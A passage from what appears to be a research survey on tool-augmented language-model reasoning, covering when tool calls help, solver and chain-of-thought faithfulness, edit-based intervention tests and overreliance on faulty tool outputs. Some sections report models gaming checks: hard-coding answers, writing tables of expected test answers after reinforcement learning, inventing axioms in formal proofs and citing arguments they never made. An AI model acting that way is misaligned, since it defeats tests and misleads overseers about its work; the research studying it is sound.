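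| Model | Simple, no tool | Simple, tool offered | Calls | Complex, no tool | Complex, tool offered | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 | 62.9 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 | 94.2 | 0.98 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 1.26 |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2 | 90.2 | 0.09 | 26.1 | 54.5 | 0.10 |

Gemini called the tool about as often on questions it could already answer as on those it usually got wrong. GPT-5.2 called it twice as often on complex questions, but still on at most a fifth of them. Zeng and colleagues report a similar pattern on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

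The apparent losses on simple questions and gains on complex ones come partly from how the questions were sorted. Some questions counted as complex only because the model was unlucky in its eight attempts, and its score on those would probably have risen in a second set of attempts even without a tool. Others counted as simple only because the model was lucky, and its score on those would probably have fallen. A fair comparison would have sorted the questions using one set of attempts and measured the no-tool score on another.

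GLM-4.6's score on complex questions rose by 28.4 points with the tool, but the tool can account for at most 10 of them. The model made 0.10 calls per complex question, so it used the tool in at most 10% of attempts, and could have gained no more than 10 points even if every call had turned a failure into a success. The remaining 18 or more points must have another cause, such as luck in the sorting or a difference in the prompt.

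When tools are available, accuracy can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) compares five wordings of the same instructions. With tools, Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on mathematics varied by as much as 36 points between wordings. A single test of a model with and without an optional tool may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the tool.

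Some unnecessary tool calls are easy to avoid. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct solutions with few calls. It made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 3%.

### Longer reasoning in place of tool calls

A model without an interpreter can write out the calculation. In Ni's tests of Gemini 3 on longer numbers, extended reasoning helped most with procedures such as arithmetic, where the gain was 28.7 points, compared with 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing numbers or converting them between formats. Written steps help with carries, but they don't change how the model splits a number into tokens.

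The reasoning took about 6,000 tokens per request, while a line of Python that does the same arithmetic would usually take a few dozen. On shorter numbers, the extra reasoning lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%.

Pati and colleagues conclude from their results on search problems that reasoning and tool calls are partly interchangeable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no extended reasoning, scored 70.5% with Python, while GPT-5.5 scored slightly less, 66.9%, without Python. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would run one model at several reasoning budgets, each with and without Python.

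Srivastava and colleagues varied the reasoning budget from none to the maximum. On hard tasks, the longer budget improved weaker models by 24% to 44% but OpenAI's o3 by less than 4%, which suggests that extra reasoning stops helping at some point.

Tool calls can reduce the total text a model writes, as they did for the student model that Cheng, Zhang and colleagues trained to make many short calls. Pati and colleagues found that some models became cheaper per correct answer with Python because the calls replaced long passages of reasoning, while other models spent many rounds correcting their code.

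Token counts only roughly predict the running time of solutions that use tools. Each time a tool returns a result, the model continues from a longer history, which takes more computing time and memory. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.625 between token count and running time for these solutions, compared with 0.925 for a measure that accounts for the growing history and the hardware. Many short tool calls may therefore save tokens without saving as much time.

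### When a problem depends on the solver

PAL can produce a large gain even when the numbers are small. On Gao and colleagues' object-counting task, Codex scored 73.0% with chain of thought and 96.7% with PAL. On another of their tasks, which involved following instructions such as repeating "duck" four times and adding "quack" halfway through, it scored 81.3% when answering directly, only 68.8% with chain of thought, and 90.6% with PAL. These tasks need very little arithmetic, but the model must keep exact track of many small items. On word problems with a single operation, PAL's lead over chain of thought was only 2.7 points.

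The gain also depends on the tool doing most of the computation. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, tools raised accuracy on questions about networks by 11 to 24 points over the paper's baseline. When the tools could only list a node's neighbours and check whether two nodes were linked, the gain disappeared for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. In mathematics, where the models had to combine the returned values themselves, most models did worse with tools than when they reasoned without them.

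When every answer must come from the solver, the gain follows directly from two probabilities:

gain = P(correct program) − P(correct answer without the solver)

A model therefore depends on the solver when it can write a program for the whole computation but can't reliably carry out that computation within its token limit. This was true of Codex on most of GSM-Hard. It is no longer true of current models on GSM8K, because they can reliably do the computation themselves. Codex often didn't benefit from the solver on StrategyQA because it couldn't write a program for the whole computation.

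The amount of work a solver does is a poor substitute for measuring these probabilities. In *MathConstraint*, the reference solver's time on a problem hardly predicted whether models would answer it correctly (the correlation was −0.15 without tools and −0.14 with them). A model may recognize the structure of a problem that takes a solver several minutes, yet be unable to write out the many steps needed for one that the solver finishes in a fraction of a second.

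## What running the program guarantees about the explanation

When a solver runs a program, the program can faithfully explain a wrong answer, as with Bob's books, or return the right answer while explaining very little.

### What the guarantee covers

If a system's answer is whatever a deterministic solver returns, anyone can rerun the program and get the same answer. The program therefore accurately explains the step from program to answer. With a chain of thought, the model writes the answer itself after the reasoning, and may or may not have used that reasoning to get it.

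*Logic-LM* describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The formulation must be correct to guarantee a correct answer, but not to guarantee faithfulness in the sense used here. In the golf puzzle, the formula `Dan > Eve` was wrong, yet it determined what the solver returned. Faithfulness is guaranteed only if the answer is the solver's output, so the guarantee does not hold when Logic-LM falls back on chain of thought, or when a model reads a tool's output and then writes its own answer.

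The guarantee does not cover the translation from *x* to *z*, which Lyu and colleagues concede remains opaque. Running the program doesn't show whether it matches the question, whether the English comments match the code, why the model wrote this program and not another, or whether the model had already reached an answer. Semantic errors like the one in the golf puzzle occur when the program doesn't match the question. The other gaps can exist even when the answer is right.

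Take the bakery that starts with 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back. One program computes the answer:

```python
loaves = 200
sold = 93 + 39
answer = loaves - sold + 6
```

Another assigns it as a constant:

```python
# Subtract the loaves sold from 200, then add the 6 returned.
answer = 74
```

Both programs return 74, and both satisfy the guarantee. The one-line program accurately shows that Python got 74 from the language model. The model did all the arithmetic itself, so the solver couldn't protect against mistakes. The comment describes the right method, but Python ignores comments. The programs give different answers only if the problem changes, for example if the bakery starts with 300 loaves. Changing one number in the longer program then gives 174, but the one-line program still returns 74.

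### Comments and code

Since Python ignores comments, a model can write misleading ones without losing accuracy. Lyu and colleagues found that GSM8K scores hardly changed when they removed the comments. They also tested three rules for keeping the comments consistent with the code. Enforcing all three lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.0 points, or about 66 questions.

A rule about comments can't change what a program returns, so the loss in accuracy must mean that enforcement led to different programs or threw out some that would have given the right answer. Some of the correct programs probably had comments that broke the rules. A violation such as a wrong subquestion number is harmless to a reader, but a comment that describes addition above a line that subtracts is misleading.

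Very small models can write explanations that don't match the code at all. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that learned to explain code. Their internal states contained accurate information about the code, and they labeled it correctly, but their fluent prose described a different algorithm. They correctly stated how the running time grows with the input in only about 18% of cases, while guessing at random among the three possible categories would have scored 33%. Current models are far more capable, so this is evidence that such mismatches can happen, but it doesn't show how often they do.

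### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

Lyu and colleagues asked annotators to judge only reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, so the study measured how often a right answer came with sound reasoning. The annotators judged more than 90% of the chains for maths problems correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA. These rates are approximate because the annotators made some mistakes.

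StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can easily be right for the wrong reason. In the question about whether a pear sinks, a model that gave the pear's density as 0.2 instead of 0.6 would still correctly answer no. A faulty maths program is less likely to be right by accident, because it has to produce one particular number.

The published figures fit this explanation. Faithful CoT answered 63.0% of StrategyQA questions correctly. If the annotators' rate held for all the correct answers, sound chains produced about 42 points of that accuracy and flawed ones about 21. The other 37% of answers were wrong, including roughly 11 points from syntax errors. With those errors excluded, flawed chains led to the right answer about 45% of the time (21 out of 47), not far from the 50% expected from a coin toss.

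The study gives more evidence about whether the programs matched the questions than about how the model produced them. An annotator can confirm that a reasoning chain is sound without learning whether the model reached its answer by following it.

### Models that solve the problem before writing the program

Codex probably seldom wrote programs that merely restated an answer it already had, because it could rarely answer a GSM8K problem directly. Current reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before the first line of code, so they could solve the problem themselves before writing the program.

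Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 such solutions from three open models. The models wrote Python, Z3 or PDDL for problems in calendar scheduling, planning meetings across a city, logic-grid puzzles and stacking blocks. Most of the prompts told the models to let the program solve the problem. Another language model then labelled each paragraph of the reasoning by whether it did the solver's job, meaning that it tried out possible values or ruled them out. Its labels agreed with a human's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

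The models did some of the solver's work themselves in 85% of their reasoning traces, and this work took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of traces, the model stated a complete answer before writing the program. This effort had no detectable association with whether the program was correct.

Most programs still recomputed the answer. The table covers the 1,791 programs that ran, and its last column shows how many were correct when the model had already reached a wrong answer in its reasoning.

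| How the program gets its answer | Programs | Correct despite a wrong answer in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computes it independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |
| Computes it, with some decisions already fixed | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searches, but in a way chosen to return the earlier answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Prints it as a constant | 47 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-OSS-120B wrote one of the 47 constant programs for a task about meeting a friend named Robert. It worked out in its reasoning that it should leave Nob Hill at 10:58, travel for 17 minutes and meet him at the Presidio from 11:15 to 1:15. The program only prints four prewritten sentences describing this schedule. The schedule is correct, so the program passed, as did the other 25 constant programs for which the reasoning had reached a correct answer. Checking only the output could not have distinguished these 26 programs from programs that searched.

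Programs that simply printed an answer the model already had made up only 2.6% of those that ran, and 40 of the 47 came from GPT-OSS on meeting planning in Python. Models often had the answer in advance, but the other programs usually computed it again, which gives the user some protection against a slip in the first computation. But the program does not necessarily show how the model originally found the answer.

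The second computation is also not always as independent as a user would want. Of the 84 programs labelled independent that the model wrote after a wrong answer, 37 returned the same wrong answer. The model may have misread the problem once and used that misreading in both the answer and the program, or the labelling model may have missed a subtler influence of the answer on the program.

Amonkar and colleagues added warnings to the prompt to stop the models from solving problems in their reasoning, but these reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. In meeting planning, the warnings cut the number of constant programs GPT-OSS wrote from 40 to one or none. However, the number of programs with some decisions already fixed rose from 11 to 15 with one warning and fell to 7 with the other.

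Hiding the values worked much better. The team replaced names, times and durations with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`, which the program could look up only when it ran. The tokens spent on solving fell by 97%, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. This is a practical version of changing the bakery's 200 loaves, because a model that never sees the values can't write the answer as a constant. The method requires a problem whose values can be separated from its structure, and the team tried it on only the two scheduling tasks.

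### Written steps and internal computation

Amonkar and colleagues could study only what the models wrote. They left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because those models' providers return at most a summary of the reasoning. A model might reach an answer internally before it writes one, or write steps that it doesn't use. Most research on this problem concerns how a chain of thought leads to an answer, the step from *z* to *y*. When a solver runs the program, the program determines the answer by design, so for these systems the findings matter mainly as clues about how the model translates the problem into a program.

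An early way to test whether a model uses its written steps was to tamper with them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short or inserted mistakes and recorded whether a 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model's original chain led to the correct answer, 7.2%. When the team changed the 24% to 20% in the chain, the model clearly used the altered step. It calculated 6% and, since that wasn't one of the options, picked 4.67%.

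Removing the written steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, the algebra test, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Larger models relied less on the steps on most tasks, perhaps because they could answer more questions without writing them. Similarly, a strong model that reasons at length about an easy word problem might write the same program if its reasoning were cut short. The reasoning would then not explain the program, even if it looked sensible.

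In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models small puzzles such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, and asked for A. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a variable's value from the model's internal state at a given point in the text. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the probes predicted B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. During the chain, both figures rose to nearly 100%. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

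The team also tested cause and effect with causal patching. Copying internal states from another problem into the part of the text containing the chain could change the final answer, while copying them into the question did not. They conclude that the models compute each step's answer as they write, and that the chain faithfully reflects the computation.

When one of their puzzles included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, the probes never read its value reliably. The models seem not to calculate values they don't need. A model that writes `sold = 93 + 39` for Python to run doesn't need the sum, 132, so it may never calculate it, which fits Codex's low score without the solver.

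The evidence for this conclusion is narrow, since the puzzles used single-digit numbers and the prompts showed the models exactly what form of chain to write. Kudo and colleagues also explicitly leave aside how the question leads a model to write a particular chain, which is the step from *x* to *z* that a solver doesn't explain.

The timing can differ on other tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) examines when a model's final answer becomes detectable, either by probing its internal state or by forcing it to answer early. It reports that on easier questions, both methods revealed the answer well before the model indicated it in writing. On harder questions, the answer emerged more gradually, as the model wrote.

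*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that a model choosing whether to act or abstain decides late in its reasoning. The team scored probes on how well they distinguished the possible decisions, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes still scored no better than about 0.68, statistically the same as a text-only classifier (0.631). At the end they scored 0.976. The paper warns that a probe applied so late may only be detecting what the model has just written. This objection applies less to Kudo and colleagues' results, because their probes could read values a few tokens before they appeared in the text and because copying internal states changed the answers.

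If translation works the same way, a model may compute the answer to an easy problem before it writes any code, but compute the answer to a hard one only while writing it. Researchers could test this by probing the model's internal state for the final answer just before the first line of the program. Finding the answer there would show that the model could have written the program to fit it, but not that it did.

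Another line of research removes knowledge from the model itself. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object that deleting a step from the text leaves the same information in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The model may simply fill in what is missing. Their method therefore has four stages:

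1. The model writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question.
2. Further training makes the content of one step less probable while preserving other knowledge as far as possible.
3. The altered model answers the question directly, without a chain.
4. If the answer changes, the team concludes that the model had relied on the information in that step.

The main score is the share of questions for which unlearning at least one step changes the answer. Tutek and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model may have several routes to the same answer and lose only one.

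The lower bound holds only if the answers change for the intended reason, and often they may not. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Llama 3 8B and added two controls. Unlearning the model's own steps changed 36.3% of the answers, compared with 22.1% for unlearning an irrelevant step and 24.7% for unlearning the right words in a shuffled order. In one case, a model changed its answer about which object refracts light after unlearning a sentence about how long things take to decompose.

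Subtracting the controls leaves 14.2 or 11.6 points that might reflect the content of the reasoning, and much less for a 70-billion-parameter model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge that simple subtraction may not remove the side effects exactly. The scoring rule is also a problem, because a question counts if the answer changes after any step in any of five rounds of unlearning. A longer chain therefore has more chances to produce a change by accident, and the control scores did rise with the number of steps.

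Researchers could test translation in a similar way by making a model unlearn that a dozen is 12 and then prompting it again for the program about Claire's omelettes. If the new program no longer divided by 12, and unlearning an unrelated fact had no such effect, the stored fact probably shaped the original program. This would still not explain why the model converted eggs to dozens. Few studies have tested translation directly in this way, so most of what these experiments imply for programs is extrapolation.

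Tutek and colleagues also asked people which steps seemed to support the answer. People's judgments did not align well with the steps that unlearning identified as important. The mismatch may be partly due to faults in the unlearning test, but it is a reason not to treat Lyu and colleagues' human ratings as evidence of how Codex arrived at its programs.

Researchers also disagree about what a faithful explanation has to include. Tutek and colleagues cite earlier findings that cues in a prompt can sway a model's answer without the model mentioning them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) studies questions that begin with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. It argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. Programs raise the same difficulty, because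 a hint could lead a model to choose the reading of an ambiguous question that gives the suggested answer. The program would then run normally without revealing the hint.

### Whether a checkable program is enough

Why the model wrote a particular program hardly matters to someone who only wants to know how many minutes Royce needs to shingle a house. The answer is right if the program matches the question, and a reader can check that line by line, just as mathematicians judge a proof without asking what inspired it. A user can also run the program with different numbers, which would quickly expose a hard-coded answer. Neither check requires knowledge of the model's internal computation.

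This argument is strongest for short programs that contain all the relevant facts. It is weaker for StrategyQA, where the reader must also know whether the facts are true, and for programs too long or specialized for the reader to read. It also assumes that somebody reads the code. Amonkar and colleagues' constant programs would pass a check of the output alone, but anyone who glanced at the code would notice them.

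People who oversee a model across many tasks need to predict what it will do in cases they haven't examined, so it matters to them why it wrote a particular program. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers rewarded Gemma3-4B, a small model, for writing code that passed visible tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model often wrote a table of the expected answers instead of solving the task, while its reasoning contained only generic remarks about debugging. Many solutions then failed hidden tests. Other training methods made the model more likely to mention the table in its reasoning but did not necessarily stop it from using one.

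Here the program was more informative than the reasoning because anyone reading the code could find the table, which supports the case for checkable programs. But a reader can't tell from one such solution whether the model failed to find a general method or had learned to aim for the tests, and these problems need different remedies.

Formal proofs allow shortcuts that are harder to see. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* examines whether models distort a problem when translating it into formal language so that a proof will succeed. Models rarely did this when they wrote the translation and the proof together. When the experimenters separated the two stages, GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms while writing the proof, which they could detect by comparing its output across the stages. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a language-model judge failed to detect this. A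 proof checker would accept a valid proof from an invented axiom or a mistranslated premise.

A program that the user has read and understood is enough for a single answer, but not when a model will write thousands of programs that nobody reads. Amonkar and colleagues reasonably argue for evaluating how models arrive at their programs as well as what the programs return. Some safeguards work even without knowing how a model arrived at its program. For example, withholding the values until the program runs prevents the model from writing the answer as a constant, though it can still get the structure of the problem wrong.

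## Testing whether answers follow the program and the tool's output

If a solver produces the answer, changing the program changes the answer, but a language model that reads the program and then writes the answer itself can ignore the change. Researchers test for this by editing what a model has written and letting it finish.

### How an intervention test works

Lanham and colleagues ran such a test by changing a percentage in a chain of thought, and the bakery problem allows a similar one. If the written steps say that the bakery sold 132 loaves and an experimenter changes this to 142, the steps lead to 64 instead of 74. A model that still answers 74 didn't get its answer from the changed steps, and most likely went back to the question.

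An edit gives a clear result only if it implies exactly one new answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step in an agent's free-form reasoning with a thought that contradicts it, then reruns the agent from that point. The agent writes new steps and could reasonably reach several different answers, so an unchanged answer may only mean that the agent recovered from the contradiction.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer.

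| Dataset | Task | Intermediate structure | Edit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | Checklist of true-or-false items | Flip items | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Fact-check a claim | Yes-or-no answers to subquestions | Flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | Query | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Predict a function's output | Trace of variable values | Change a value | 788 |

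The researchers tested twelve open models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and no extended reasoning. After each model had written a structure and an answer, they started a new reply with an edited structure, followed by words such as "Final grade", so that the model only had to add the answer.

One RiceChem question asks why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom, and why the fifth is so much harder than the fourth. The grade is the number of checklist items marked true. For one student's answer, Qwen-3 8B correctly marked seven of the eight items true and gave a grade of 7. The team changed one of the seven to false, and the model gave a 6, as the edited checklist required.

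When a model's own checklist was wrong, the team replaced it with the correct one. Qwen-3 8B gave another student a 6, although only two items should have been true. Given the correct checklist, it lowered the grade to 2. The paper says the model's original checklist supported the 6, but the checklist printed in the paper has only four true items. The model followed the correct checklist even though it had not followed its own.

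Two scores separate these cases. Let *m* be the structure the model wrote, *y* its answer, *m*\* the edited structure, *y*\* the answer after the edit, and *C* the rule that turns a structure into an answer. The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all *N* examples:

F_ID = (1/*N*) Σ [*C*(*m*) = *y*]

F_Strong = (1/*N*) Σ [*C*(*m*) = *y* and *C*(*m*\*) = *y*\*]

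F_ID is the share of examples in which the original answer matches the model's own structure. ID stands for "in-distribution", which here means before any edit. F_Strong also requires the new answer to match the edited structure. The first student counts towards both scores. The second counts towards neither, because the checklist implied a 4 and the model gave a 6.

### How often the answers followed the edits

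The table shows averages over the twelve models, in percent, calculated from the paper's main results. The last column, F_Strong divided by F_ID, is the share of originally consistent answers that also followed the edit.

| Dataset | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap | Followed the edit, if consistent before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63.3 | 45.6 | 17.7 | 72 |
| AVeriTeC | 69.8 | 45.6 | 24.3 | 65 |
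| TabFact | 29.2 | 21.9 | 7.3 | 75 |
| CRUXEval | 46.3 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 49 |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on every dataset except TabFact. The small gap on TabFact is misleading, because a gap can't be larger than F_ID. Llama 3.2 3B has no gap there only because its answers never matched its queries, even before the edit. Among answers that were consistent before the edit, models ignored the edit about as often on TabFact as on RiceChem.

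The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest gap. On CRUXEval, its answers matched its own traces 74% of the time, but only 16% of its answers were consistent both before and after the edit. One of the paper's examples suggests why. A function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so for an input of 3 the trace contains `y = 4` and the output is 8. The team changes the trace to `y = 7`, which implies an output of 14. A model that answers 8 has ignored the edited trace but given the function's correct output.

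In cases like this, the test measures whether the model follows the edited structure when it conflicts with the question. A teacher who overrules one item on a checklist would want that, but someone who had made a typing error would not. The standard prompt did not tell the models that anyone might have edited their work.

Somov and colleagues describe stronger instructions as having limited and inconsistent effects, but they base this mainly on two models with 8 billion parameters. Their full results include some large gains on AVeriTeC. When the prompt described the structure as the ultimate truth, F_Strong rose from 46% to 65% for Qwen-3 14B, from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B. At least some of the larger models had therefore probably been treating the edits as mistakes. For Qwen3-235B, however, F_Strong fell from 10% to 1%.

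The team also trained two models with direct preference optimization (DPO), using pairs of answers to teach the models to prefer the answer that followed the edit over the one that stuck to the original. Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong on RiceChem rose from 52% to 73%. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% but its F_Strong slipped from 31% to 29%, so the model learned to do the task without learning to follow the checklist.

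Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a model's work by correcting its checklist. But the choice of examples may explain part of the difference. The team could correct a structure only when the model had got it wrong, and those examples are probably harder in other ways too.

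### Handing the final step to a function

In a further experiment with eight models, Somov and colleagues had an external function apply the rule. For a checklist, the model had to call the function with a list of true and false values, and the function's output counted as the answer. Most of the gaps fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were on RiceChem, where two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, had gaps of 26 and 18 points.

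The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain because the baseline gaps differ between the main results and the discussion of this experiment. The main results, used here, give gaps of 41 points for Qwen-3 8B and 17 for Qwen-3 1.7B, while the discussion gives 63 and 62. The gap fell to 3 points or less for both models.

The function may have helped because the models had trouble applying the rule themselves, or because it stopped them from going straight from the question to the answer. The paper concludes that the problem is largely computational. This fits the results on RiceChem, where Qwen-3 1.7B's grade matched its own checklist only 44% of the time before any edits. The gaps there were also fairly small for the largest models, which presumably count better.

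That explanation doesn't fit CRUXEval. A model that can trace a whole function can surely double 7, so Qwen3-235B must usually have been answering from the code. The paper reaches the same conclusion. On AVeriTeC, the models clearly had a shortcut, since they judged 82% of claims correctly without a checklist. But the prompt's instructions don't explain how the checklist determines the verdict. The models had to infer the rule from solved examples, so some may simply have been unsure of it.

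The function removes both the calculation and the shortcut, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Showing the model the edited structure without the original question would help to separate them. If the model then gave the right answer, it would have been able to apply the rule all along.

The test also measures much less when the model can call the function. The function applies the rule perfectly, so the test only checks whether the model copied the structure into the call. A model can pass by copying eight true-or-false values without using them in any reasoning.

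Accuracy fell on three of the four datasets when models used the function, from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. Some calls may have been malformed, but accuracy also fell because a function that applies the rule to a bad structure will nearly always be wrong. Models that answered for themselves could bypass a bad structure and still be right, though this made them less faithful.

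### Correct answers with thin justifications

A tool can also change how a model justifies its answer. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not enough for a full solution. They gave 1,000 of these to seven models, with and without a code interpreter. GPT-5 then compared each model's two solutions for errors of logic, unsupported assumptions, unsuitable strategies and mistakes in algebra or arithmetic. The team judged the reasoning only where the final answer was correct, so that accuracy would not affect the comparison.

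The table shows accuracy and how often GPT-5 preferred each version, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, with Python | No-tool solution preferred | Python solution preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
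| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 19.3 points is for o4-mini. Its statement that solutions without tools won up to 41.5% more often is a relative difference for GPT-4.1 mini, whose no-tool solutions won 58.6% of comparisons, against 41.4% for its solutions with tools. GPT-5 picked the no-tool solutions more often for five of the seven models. The other two, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, gained the most accuracy from Python, so better answers and worse reasoning were less closely linked than the averages suggest.

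With Python, arithmetic errors became less common, while errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common for nearly every model. Solutions also left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% without Python. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the problem "tool-induced myopia", meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. They found it in 54.3% of the 70 solutions they read, but they had chosen these for their high risk of showing it, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of how common the problem is overall.

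One example problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that two of the products add up to the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script, which found sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. It then wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". The answer is right, but a search up to some limit can't rule out solutions with larger numbers.

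A short argument is enough to complete a proof. If the smallest number is *n*, the largest possible product is (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5), and the smallest possible sum of the other two products is *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2). The sum is larger than the product whenever *n* is above 6, so only six cases remain, and a script can check them all.

Gemini's justification is thin but not unfaithful, because it attributes the answer to a search, and the answer apparently did come from one. It would be unfaithful if it presented some other route as the source. o4-mini came closer to this on a problem that involves finding how many squares of a 7 × 7 board a chess piece can visit without repeating one, if every move takes it to a neighbouring column. The model derived a bound that was far too weak, then asserted that a sharper counting argument gives 43, without providing the argument. It mentioned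 a computer search only as one possible way to find a suitable path.

43 is correct and has a short proof. The piece alternates between odd and even columns, and the even columns have 21 squares, so it can visit at most 22 squares in the odd columns, for a total of 43. If o4-mini got 43 from a search, its reference to a counting argument misrepresents where the number came from. The team's scores can't settle whether it did, because they measure only whether a solution is complete and sound.

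Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In one, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code results only as helpful hints. GPT-5 preferred the resulting solutions to the ordinary Python ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. In the other, they used DPO to train the model on pairs of solutions with the same correct answer, one with full reasoning and one that relied on the tool's output. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and they left out fewer reference steps. Accuracy rose to 27.6%, a gain of only about six problems. A separate model that scores individual steps gave the trained model's reasoning 83.3%, down from 85.9% before training. The training seems to have made the solutions more complete without making each step more reliable.

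### When the model writes the final answer

In these experiments, the model read the interpreter's output and then wrote the answer. Most systems that call a tool repeatedly work this way, and so give up the guarantee that comes with running a single program. The answer *y* no longer depends on one program alone. It depends on everything in front of the model, which includes the question *x*, each program *z* and each output *o*:

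*y* = Model(*x*, *z*₁, *o*₁, *z*₂, *o*₂, …)

Each output still follows from its program, but the final answer *y* need not agree with any of the outputs. The model can miscopy a digit, use an early result instead of a later one, or answer with a figure it worked out itself. Nearly all of THINC-4B's answers appeared in the interpreter's output, but even an answer that appears there may have come from somewhere else.

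The loop has an advantage when the tool is wrong, because a model that reads the solver's result has a chance to reject it, while a system that copies the result into the answer will pass on every fault. Experimenters can test whether the model simply follows the result with another intervention, this time changing the tool's output instead of the model's own text and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

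### Wrong results from a tool

In an early test of this kind, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 short sums, each with a result from a broken calculator that had a wrong digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below what the models achieved without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. A simple warning that the tool could make mistakes raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with chain of thought from 46% to 81%.

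Many newer models still copy wrong results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had 14 models solve 300 arithmetic problems with a code interpreter. The team multiplied or divided every number the programs printed by a factor of up to 2, and on half of the problems also reversed the sign. An output of 280 might become 308 or −308. On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they could solve without the tool.

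The models differed widely in how often they gave the wrong number when the tool's output was altered, and skill at arithmetic doesn't explain why. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 94% of the problems without a tool, but with the altered outputs, GPT-5.4 nano gave the wrong number 60.4% of the time and Gemini 8.3%. Making the errors much larger, by factors of up to about 100, lowered the average rate only to 24.5%. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, the average rate was 21.5%.

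Some of this trust is reasonable. The models averaged 85.3% without the tool. If a real interpreter returned a wrong number once in a thousand runs, it would be right in more than 99% of its disagreements with such a model. Li and colleagues trained a model to stop rechecking Python's arithmetic because the rechecking wasted tokens. But this argument applies only to results that look possible. If a sum that should be positive comes back negative, that is a sign that something has gone wrong, however reliable the tool usually is.

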